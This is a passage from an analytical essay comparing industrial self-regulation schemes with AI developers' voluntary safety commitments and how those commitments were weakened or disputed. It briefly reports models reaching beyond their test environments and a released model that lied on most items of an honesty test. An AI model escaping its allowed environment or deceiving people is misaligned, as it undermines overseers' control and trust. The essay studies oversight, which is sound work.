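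Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. In their data, companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records at the time they set them than earlier companies did. One would expect this if companies had noticed that nobody punished failure and had begun to make promises they did not mean to keep. But leaders usually move first in any field, so the later companies might have had worse records anyway.

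The defence also depends on somebody remembering the promise. After FedEx admitted that it had missed its target and explained that sustainable aviation fuel was in short supply, several news and trade articles examined the problem. But Jiang and colleagues found no news articles about the disappearance of targets at the 320 companies that stopped reporting.

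## What process labels and certificates achieved

A company that quietly drops a climate target usually goes unnoticed. A certified management system should make it harder to let a commitment lapse, because an auditor returns every year. The best-known certificate of this kind is for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted in 1996. By 2019, more than 485,000 facilities worldwide had one.

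Coglianese describes the system in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*. The company writes an environmental policy, chooses almost any goals it likes, draws up procedures for reaching them, monitors whether staff follow the procedures, and corrects what goes wrong. One factory might try to save water while another tries to produce less hazardous waste, and neither has to reach a particular level of performance beyond what the law already requires.

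An outside auditor then reads the documents, interviews managers or production-line workers, and decides whether the system meets the standard and whether people follow it. The auditor returns every year and reassesses the whole system every three years. A plant therefore needs documented procedures to be certified, however clean it is, and can hold a certificate while polluting heavily if it follows them. ISO has since published a similar standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

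As safeguards, auditors must be accredited and may not sell consulting services to a company that wants their certificate. But a company that fails an audit can correct the faults and still be certified, and it does not have to publish the results. Coglianese considers the loss of a certificate "hardly a realistic possibility".

### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, began in 1989 without outside auditors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the code a condition of membership. The industry badly needed better publicity because a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% to 58% over the 1980s.

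The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to achieve "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but chose the amount themselves. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

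US plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, which let King and Lenox compare members with the rest of the industry. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected that year from a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

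Members started out dirtier than similar non-members and improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members increased the rate at which they cut emissions by about 11 percentage points a year, while members increased theirs by only about 2. One explanation King and Lenox suggest is that the scheme drew outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined, which gave those companies more reason to clean up.

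This does not prove that the code made members worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox are more confident that the code did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

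A member could still have cited impressive figures, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes such figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. This figure compares members with their own past, so it cannot show whether they did better than they would have without the scheme.

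### How self-selection can mislead in either direction

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary scheme, so members and non-members may differ before the scheme has done anything. Suppose that, with or without the scheme, keen companies cut their pollution by 6% a year and struggling companies cut theirs by 2%. If only the keen companies join, the scheme appears to triple the rate of improvement even though it has no effect. If only the struggling companies join, because they need the good publicity, it appears to slow improvement.

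An early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) gave raw figures showing that air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s among Responsible Care members, compared with 2.6% among non-members. But members started with more pollution per employee, and dirtier plants may have more cheap improvements left to make.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons for joining the scheme that were unrelated to the plant they were studying, so that they could separate the scheme's effect from the reasons for joining it. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. That pressure would not directly change the Louisiana plant's emissions, so any change there is more likely to come from membership. This reasoning would fail if Dow also used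 what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

In the published version, plants owned by members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically similar plants owned by non-members. This is a large difference, since the average plant was cutting its pollution by only about 4% a year. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no significant average difference in its main results. The size of the harm is therefore doubtful, but neither version found that the scheme reduced pollution on average.

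The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones elsewhere, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

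Part of the explanation may be that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and halt its production, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on the neighbours. A company therefore has reasons of its own to follow good advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody checks. AI developers may likewise follow a voluntary code on protecting their model weights from theft, since a theft would hurt them directly. They have less reason of their own to follow a code on preventing harm to strangers.

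### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certificates from independent auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system, which started in 2005. Every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited both headquarters and individual facilities. Members could choose a certificate for Responsible Care alone or one that also covered ISO 14001.

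The outside audit requirement applied to members and not to other chemical companies, so comparing the two groups could show whether an auditor made a difference. Vidovic and colleagues (2019) compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants over the same period, which removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. The final version of the study covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average.

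Certification also had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. If the code had already prevented many accidents before 2002, the auditors may also have had less left to improve.

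The most likely reason for the disappointing result on emissions is that auditors certified management systems. A member had to show that it had a process for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not have to keep its pollution below a specified level. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors measured pollution and sent the readings to a regulator that could close the plant.

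Changes in the law may also have reduced what the scheme could add. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original code in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

The industry did benefit from Responsible Care. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If members were having fewer accidents, outsiders may have been right to worry less. But King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect its members' reputations by changing public perceptions without solving the underlying problem, and something close to this seems to have happened with emissions.

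### Mixed results for ISO 14001

ISO 14001 has had outside auditors for much longer than Responsible Care, and some of its results are better. The most favourable evidence comes from *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), which studied 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. *Covenants with weak swords*, by the same researchers, looked at emissions instead of compliance. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) examined how seriously certified firms in China took the standards.

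| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Potoski and Prakash, on compliance | Certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking air pollution rules by about 25 days a year |
| *Covenants with weak swords*, on over 3,000 facilities | Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones |
| Potoski and Prakash's later book, as Coglianese reports it | Certified facilities spent about one week less out of compliance, and ranked at most three percentiles better on toxic emissions |
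| Facilities graded by how thoroughly they used the standard | Thorough users did better than uncertified facilities, but careless users and certified facilities as a whole did not |
| Christmann and Taylor | Firms chose how far to comply according to their customers' preferences and monitoring, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities |

The estimate of 25 days depends heavily on how Potoski and Prakash adjusted for self-selection. They report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The rest of the benefit comes from the model's estimate of how certified facilities would have behaved without a certificate. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to certify, as were those that received more government inspections, so certified facilities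 would plausibly have done worse than average otherwise. But the adjustment also relies on assumptions about unmeasured differences, and researchers cannot check those assumptions directly.

Coglianese accepts that the benefits in the later book are probably real but calls them "substantively underwhelming". A change of three percentiles would move a typical plant from the middle of the ranking to slightly above it. Even that may overstate the environmental gain, because some violations concern paperwork, which a management system should improve. Companies also calculate their own toxic releases, so better accounting could lower the figures without any change in pollution.

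An average may also combine facilities that use the system every day with others that only bring out the documents for the auditor. Case studies of nine certified organisations found a gap between what managers said about ISO 14001 and how people behaved. Facilities that use the standard thoroughly perform better, which suggests that it can work when staff follow it. However, a well-run company is more likely both to follow its procedures carefully and to control its pollution, so self-selection is still a problem when comparing certified facilities with each other.

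In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled the results of earlier studies of voluntary programmes and found no overall environmental advantage for participants. Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it does not remove a bias that the original studies share. It also combines studies that disagree sharply. The literature that Vidovic and colleagues review includes conflicting findings on the US government's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to reduce releases of certain toxic chemicals, which ended in 1995. Some researchers credit the programme with real reductions in pollution, while others, including Vidovic and Khanna, found it ineffective.

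### Two kinds of decoupling

In 2012 the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described two ways in which a formal policy can fail to achieve its goal. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, a factory might have a valve inspection procedure that nobody follows. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but it does little to achieve the goal. The factory's staff might inspect every valve on schedule and record the results, while most of the pollution comes from a chimney that no procedure covers.

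A competent auditor who interviews the staff and compares the records with the equipment has a good chance of discovering that nobody inspects the valves. The problem with the chimney is harder to detect, because an auditor who checks only whether people follow the procedures will find that they do and issue the certificate.

Means–ends decoupling more easily explains Responsible Care's results. If members had been polluting mainly because they ignored a useful code, outside auditors should have made them follow it, and emissions should have fallen. The careless users of ISO 14001 look more like policy–practice decoupling, since facilities that used the same standard thoroughly did better. Neither conclusion is certain. For example, the Responsible Care auditors may have been too lenient to catch members ignoring the code.

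An AI developer can also fail in both ways. It might promise to test each model for dangerous biological knowledge and then release one without running the test. Or it might run the test as promised, but with questions too easy or too narrow to reveal what the model can do. A certificate for following procedures could help prevent the first failure, but somebody would have to examine whether the test works to prevent the second.

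### When labels went with real improvement

Labels seem to work better when someone outside the scheme is also watching. A 2010 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel covered US industrial facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to policing their own compliance were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

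This result weakens the case for replacing regulation with voluntary commitments, because the commitments worked best where regulators were already active. The finding about threats is more surprising. Short and Toffel suggest that a company that commits freely may feel more obliged to follow through, while one that commits under threat may do so only to make the threat go away. A company that volunteers without a threat may also have been more willing to comply in the first place.

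King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that self-regulation had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents in the American nuclear industry. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assessed its members' plants, and a government regulator had the power to close them. Twice the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a plant. The regulator then inspected the plant, and in one case ordered a shutdown. The regulator's power may not fully explain the industry's success, because nuclear power also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and they faced less economic competition.

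Customers can provide some of the same pressure. The firms that Christmann and Taylor studied in China took compliance more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored it and seemed likely to punish failure. A factory that sells most of its output to one large buyer has good reason to satisfy that buyer. But this pressure depends on the buyer wanting what the label promises. If the buyer wants only the certificate, the factory will probably provide nothing more.

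The quality of the audit matters too. In a 2016 paper, Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team was all male or had less training or experience.

These audits were not a randomised experiment, and nobody knew the true number of violations. Factories that pay for their own audits may have better working conditions, and a factory may have fixed its problems before an auditor's second visit. Differences in working conditions don't as easily explain why trained auditors found more violations, unless companies sent their best teams to the worst factories. The finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported far more honestly once plants no longer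 chose or paid them.

A label can also be useful without changing how certified companies behave, if regulators can use it to decide where to inspect. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, found that plants were more likely to certify under Mexico's Clean Industry Program when compliance was cheap. The authorities seem to have used this information to target inspections more efficiently. This approach works only if cleaner plants are the ones that certify. Responsible Care attracted companies that were dirtier than their peers, so inspectors who treated membership as a sign of good conduct would have spent too much of their time at cleaner, non-member plants.

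## What audits of AI developers' promises have found

The White House collected voluntary commitments from 16 AI companies but set up no way to monitor compliance. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to people who report flaws in its AI systems, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

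Two researchers separately answered every question for every company and agreed 76% of the time. This is only moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded promises, such as to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", that did not specify what would count. The whole team settled the disputed answers by discussion. If careful readers disagree this often, a company can easily argue that it kept its word.

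The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

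### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company can act on a commitment without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to tell the public anything. The scores therefore measure disclosure as well as conduct. Two companies with identical security could get very different scores if only one of them described its security on its website.

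This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company has good reason to keep secret how it would catch an employee stealing its weights. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, and each of the three questions was satisfied by at least one company. Wang and colleagues conclude that other companies could probably disclose more without helping a thief.

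Some of the zeros went to companies that the commitment did not fit well. A few largely do not develop models, and Meta published the weights of its leading models for anyone to download. A similar mismatch raised scores for watermarking, which helps people recognise audio and images made by AI. Companies that made neither audio nor images still got full marks, which brought the average to 92%. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%.

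The results for bounties are better evidence of conduct. A bounty rewards outsiders who find and report a flaw, so it is of little use unless outsiders know about it. Secrecy can therefore hardly explain why eight companies scored zero on this commitment and the average was only 34%. The researchers may have missed a few programmes, since companies often bury or delete old web pages, but most of the companies that scored zero probably had no bounty programme for their AI systems.

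A passing score can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when other conduct seemed to contradict it. They also relied only on the companies' own documents, which is fair to the companies but rewards the selective disclosure that Lyon and Maxwell describe.

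### The promise to pause

In July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The article covered the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area.

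Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The grades are partly opinion. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with that policy. The institute also had to assume that official company reports were true.

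The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. This finding depends much less on the grades, because anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to putting a matching safeguard in place or pausing if a model reached a certain capability. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks such policies, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. One of the institute's reviewers describes what remains as "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. Releasing a model without the required safeguard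 would have breached the old clause, but to show a breach of the new one, an outsider would have to prove that Anthropic had failed to consider pausing.

The framework also provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and third-party checks on whether the company followed its procedures. These are process commitments, but they could make some breaches easier to detect. Under the old clause, Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached a threshold, so outsiders could not easily have shown that a decision was wrong.

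OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. The company's leaders can also override its internal Safety Advisory Group. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework but had added sections on manipulation, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and on models that only its own staff use. Meta weakened its pause commitments but added provisions on losing control of a model.

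Google DeepMind and Meta therefore covered more dangers but promised less about what they would do if they found one. A reader who judged these frameworks by their length or the number of risks they mention would have concluded that they had only improved.

The main reason companies gave was competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". One of the institute's reviewers found similar reasoning in all the developers' frameworks, which do not require developers to apply them strictly if competitors have no similar practices.

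Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the worry is sensible, because a company that must stop if its own tests go badly has the same incentive to get favourable results as a Gujarat plant that hired its own auditor. Anthropic's outside reviews may also make its measurements less biased, but Anthropic removed the automatic penalty, whereas the Gujarat reform kept its penalties.

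Developers have reversed other precise promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually changed course between 2024 and 2026. After employee protests, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

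### When a promise came due

A framework can also fail without any change to its text if the company decides that a clause does not apply. Gallagher describes three such disputes. The Midas Project chose them because they looked like failures, so they illustrate how people argue over whether a clause applies but can't be used to estimate how often developers break their promises.

xAI set one of the few numerical limits. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just below the limit at 49%. Auditors' pollution readings in Gujarat also tended to fall just below the limit there, but one score is far too little to show that xAI aimed for that result.

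In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

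Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. If OpenAI was right, the promise was much weaker than it looked, because the safeguards would depend on a capability that the company could not reliably measure, and an outsider could hardly prove that the safeguards should have applied.

That same month Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

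Although the clause was fairly precise, outsiders cannot tell whether Google ran every test it promised before the update, because they do not know when the additional tests took place or what the results were.

Nobody outside the three companies had the authority to settle these disputes before the models went on sale. Each company interpreted its own rule, and each interpretation allowed the release.

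### The 2026 accord, clause by clause

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls work. According to Mascellino, the controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment. The auditor and an internal team that also checks the controls should report to an independent committee of the board.

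The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some in a statement on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI among the six companies. The table splits the accord's clauses into separate promises.

| Promise | Deadline | Type | How a breach would show |
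|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a plan for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Process | No announcement appears |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Process | The company does not publish them, or an insider reveals that there are none |
| Ensure that models do not get into other systems in unintended ways | None | Outcome | Somebody discovers an incident and discloses it |
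| Form an internal team to monitor safety | 31 December 2026 | Process | Hard to see, since a company could rename an existing team |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Process | The company cannot name one |
| Have the auditor assess the controls | None | Process | The assessment cannot be late |
| Have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Process | Board meetings are private, and a late meeting would not break a promise to "aim" |
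| Fix the problems that the checks find | None | Partly outcome | The auditor and the board may know, but the public may not |

Every promise with a date is a process commitment. The clause on models getting into other systems comes closest to promising an outcome, but it has no date. Before signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so the clause addresses a real problem. But the December statement's deadline was for announcing a process for the controls, so a company could meet it in full and still have another incident.

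Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for an auditor to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December 2026 and receive the first report in 2029 without breaking any promise. It would be simple to add a date for the first completed audit and a promise to publish its main conclusion.

The auditor's task of assessing whether the controls work sounds more useful than the one Responsible Care gave its auditors. If auditors check whether the controls actually keep models out of other people's systems, they could reveal means–ends decoupling, which the chemical industry's certificates probably missed. They could not reveal it by checking only that staff follow the controls. The audit's value will also depend on how much the auditors can see.

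The December dates did make the accord easier to check, because in September the companies had no deadline for appointing an auditor. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

The Seoul signatories had until the French summit of February 2025 to publish safety frameworks. The deadline seems to have made many companies publish something, but it did much less to improve the quality of what they published. Wildeford, writing from the summit, listed new or updated documents from seven companies. xAI's was a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had also signed, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that neither had published a framework.

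### The case for starting with pledges

Defenders of voluntary pledges would expect an accord to begin with simple steps like these. Wildeford compares AI to early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and the government later based its formal rules on them. Companies can try a practice first, and lawmakers can then copy what worked. A bad law is harder to correct. Wildeford's example is a US environmental law whose reviews can take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects.

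A pledge may also gain some legal force without a new law. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a developer that skips the test and causes harm will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. But if four leading developers weaken their promises to pause, a fifth could point to them as evidence of normal practice.

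In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls the 2026 accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a related argument about legislation. Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the people building it should lead. On that view, a flexible pledge that companies can correct may do less damage than a precise rule that turns out to be wrong.

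Wildeford is not entirely convinced by the optimistic case. Aviation had decades to turn its customs into rules, and AI may not have that long. An industry can learn from the collapse of one dam, but it might not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe that affected everyone. Companies can also withdraw a pledge whenever they like, and they face consequences only if governments and the public are watching.

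The 2025 audit does not establish that pledges changed what companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical advice on safety frameworks, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. But companies that already cared about safety, or had the resources to publish more about it, may have been more likely to join early. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

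The same self-selection problem complicated the research on Responsible Care, and here there are no figures from before the pledge to compare with. The researchers therefore recommend that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. An honest answer to the second question would be more useful than most of the 30 scores.

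### Strategy or circumstance

The record partly supports the charge that developers choose promises they can escape. Developers made firm commitments when danger thresholds seemed distant, and four of them weakened the most burdensome one as models improved. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". If outsiders could foresee the pressure from competitors, Anthropic could have included a condition about competitors in its policy from the start, though this might have earned it less praise.

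But Anthropic may have hoped that other developers would make the same promise, which would have made competition matter less. Several did publish their own frameworks. A promise based on a hope that fails is different from one made in bad faith, even though outsiders may read identical text in both cases.

Scientific uncertainty is another possible explanation. It accounts well for the lack of numerical thresholds, which reviewers have noticed in several editions of the index, because nobody knows exactly how much help with biology makes a model too dangerous to release. But it does not explain why outsiders cannot tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, since a company can decide who has that power without any new science. It does not explain the clauses about competitors either.

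Security explains even less of the change, because publishing a promise to pause would not help a thief.

The evidence for legal caution is clearer. Just before a California law began requiring developers to follow their published frameworks, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher found this document much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Legal exposure can explain the difference, but scientific uncertainty cannot, because the company knew the same science when it wrote the thinner document. Still, a company that fully intended to follow its detailed policy might want to avoid a penalty for an honest mistake, and its lawyers would probably have recommended a thinner document whether or not it had that intention.

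There is also evidence that a company can weaken its promises without weakening its conduct. Within months of dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release without strong restrictions. It had also given up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Both decisions presumably cost it money. They are hard to explain if safety promises were only publicity, although a company can care about safety and still prefer not to bind itself.

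Even a limit that a company means sincerely can be impossible to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. If a developer does not know what its customer did, its confidence that the limit held gives others little reason to believe it.

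On balance, competition and legal caution explain the changes better than a plan to deceive. That is only partly reassuring, because both are likely to get stronger as the commercial stakes rise. The remedy also depends on the cause: a rule that binds every developer would help if the problem is competition, and confidential access for an auditor would help if it is security. Each explanation could be tested against evidence.

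| If the cause is | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Scientific uncertainty | Numerical thresholds as tests improve, including some that the company's own next model might cross |
| Legal caution | Vague public documents, but detailed internal rules that staff follow |
| Security | Exact details given in confidence to a government or auditor |
| Competition | Support for a binding rule on all developers, with its terms spelled out |
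| Honest revision | Expensive promises that become stricter as well as looser, with changes made before a test result makes them convenient |
| Strategic choice | Precise drafts made vague after a warning that the company might fall short |

Much of this evidence is inside the companies. An auditor could learn a lot from the date when staff first saw that a coming model might cross a threshold and the date when somebody first proposed loosening the clause about that threshold. A company could disclose both dates without exposing any dangerous information. Early drafts and the comments on them would reveal even more, but they will probably become public only through a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

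Some evidence on competition is already public. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. Each made this conditional on several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. They did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A developer that has given up pausing alone only because of its rivals has good reason to propose these details, since it could do so without stopping first.

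## Would outcome metrics work for frontier AI?

The Italian power company Enel had sold sustainability-linked bonds, on which the interest rate rises if the issuer misses a stated target. In 2023 it emitted 160 grams of greenhouse gases for each kilowatt-hour it generated, against a target of 148. Enel blamed the energy crisis, during which Italy had called for more coal power, but the rate on several of the bonds still rose by a quarter of a percentage point. xAI, OpenAI and Google could each argue that an awkward clause in a safety framework did not apply to them, but Enel could not make that argument because it had promised to meet a specific number.

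An AI developer could in principle accept a similar penalty for a bad safety result. Outsiders would need to be able to measure the result, and the penalty would need to be large enough to matter. Companies' sustainability promises have often failed to meet one of these conditions.

### Bonds, bonuses, offsets and ratings

The penalties on sustainability-linked bonds are usually small. In an early version of *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon estimated that issuers paid about 0.29 percentage points less interest on these bonds than on comparable ordinary bonds. For most of the bonds, the saving was larger than the maximum penalty for missing the target.

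Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for ten years at that discount, with a target due after eight years. It saves €29 million in interest. If it misses the target, it pays an extra quarter of a percentage point for the last two years, or €5 million. The size of the discount is uncertain because the market was only a few years old at the time. But issuers choose their own targets and dates, and a late date leaves few years of paying the higher rate.

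Companies also tie executives' pay to ESG goals. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), found that just over half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, did this for their chief executives. The goals usually covered a few interests of a few groups, such as employees' safety, so Bebchuk and Tallarita expected the multitask problem to hurt everyone else. In almost all cases, outsiders could not tell whether the goals were demanding or simply added to the executive's pay. This evidence shows how companies design pay, but not whether the neglected groups fared worse.

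Carbon offsets show how a metric can fail when it depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A project that protects a forest earns credits for the emissions it prevents, and companies buy the credits to set against their own emissions. The number of credits depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of how much forest people would have cut down without the project. Thales West and colleagues (2023) compared protected forests with similar unprotected ones. The projects with enough information to assess were expected to generate 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported only 5.4 million, about 6%. Benedict Probst and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of many kinds of project and concluded that less than 16% of the credits represented real cuts in emissions.

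A company can also change the quantity that earns it credit. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that chemical plants in Russia produced more of certain waste gases once they could earn credits by destroying them.

Even honest accounting can produce a number that doesn't improve when a company behaves better. NewClimate Institute describes a common method of estimating suppliers' emissions, which multiplies a company's spending by the economy's average emissions per unit of spending. A company that switches to cleaner steel at the same price gets the same estimate, which it can lower only by spending less. NewClimate would supplement emissions targets with narrower measures of change in each industry, such as the share of a carmaker's sales that are zero-emission vehicles.

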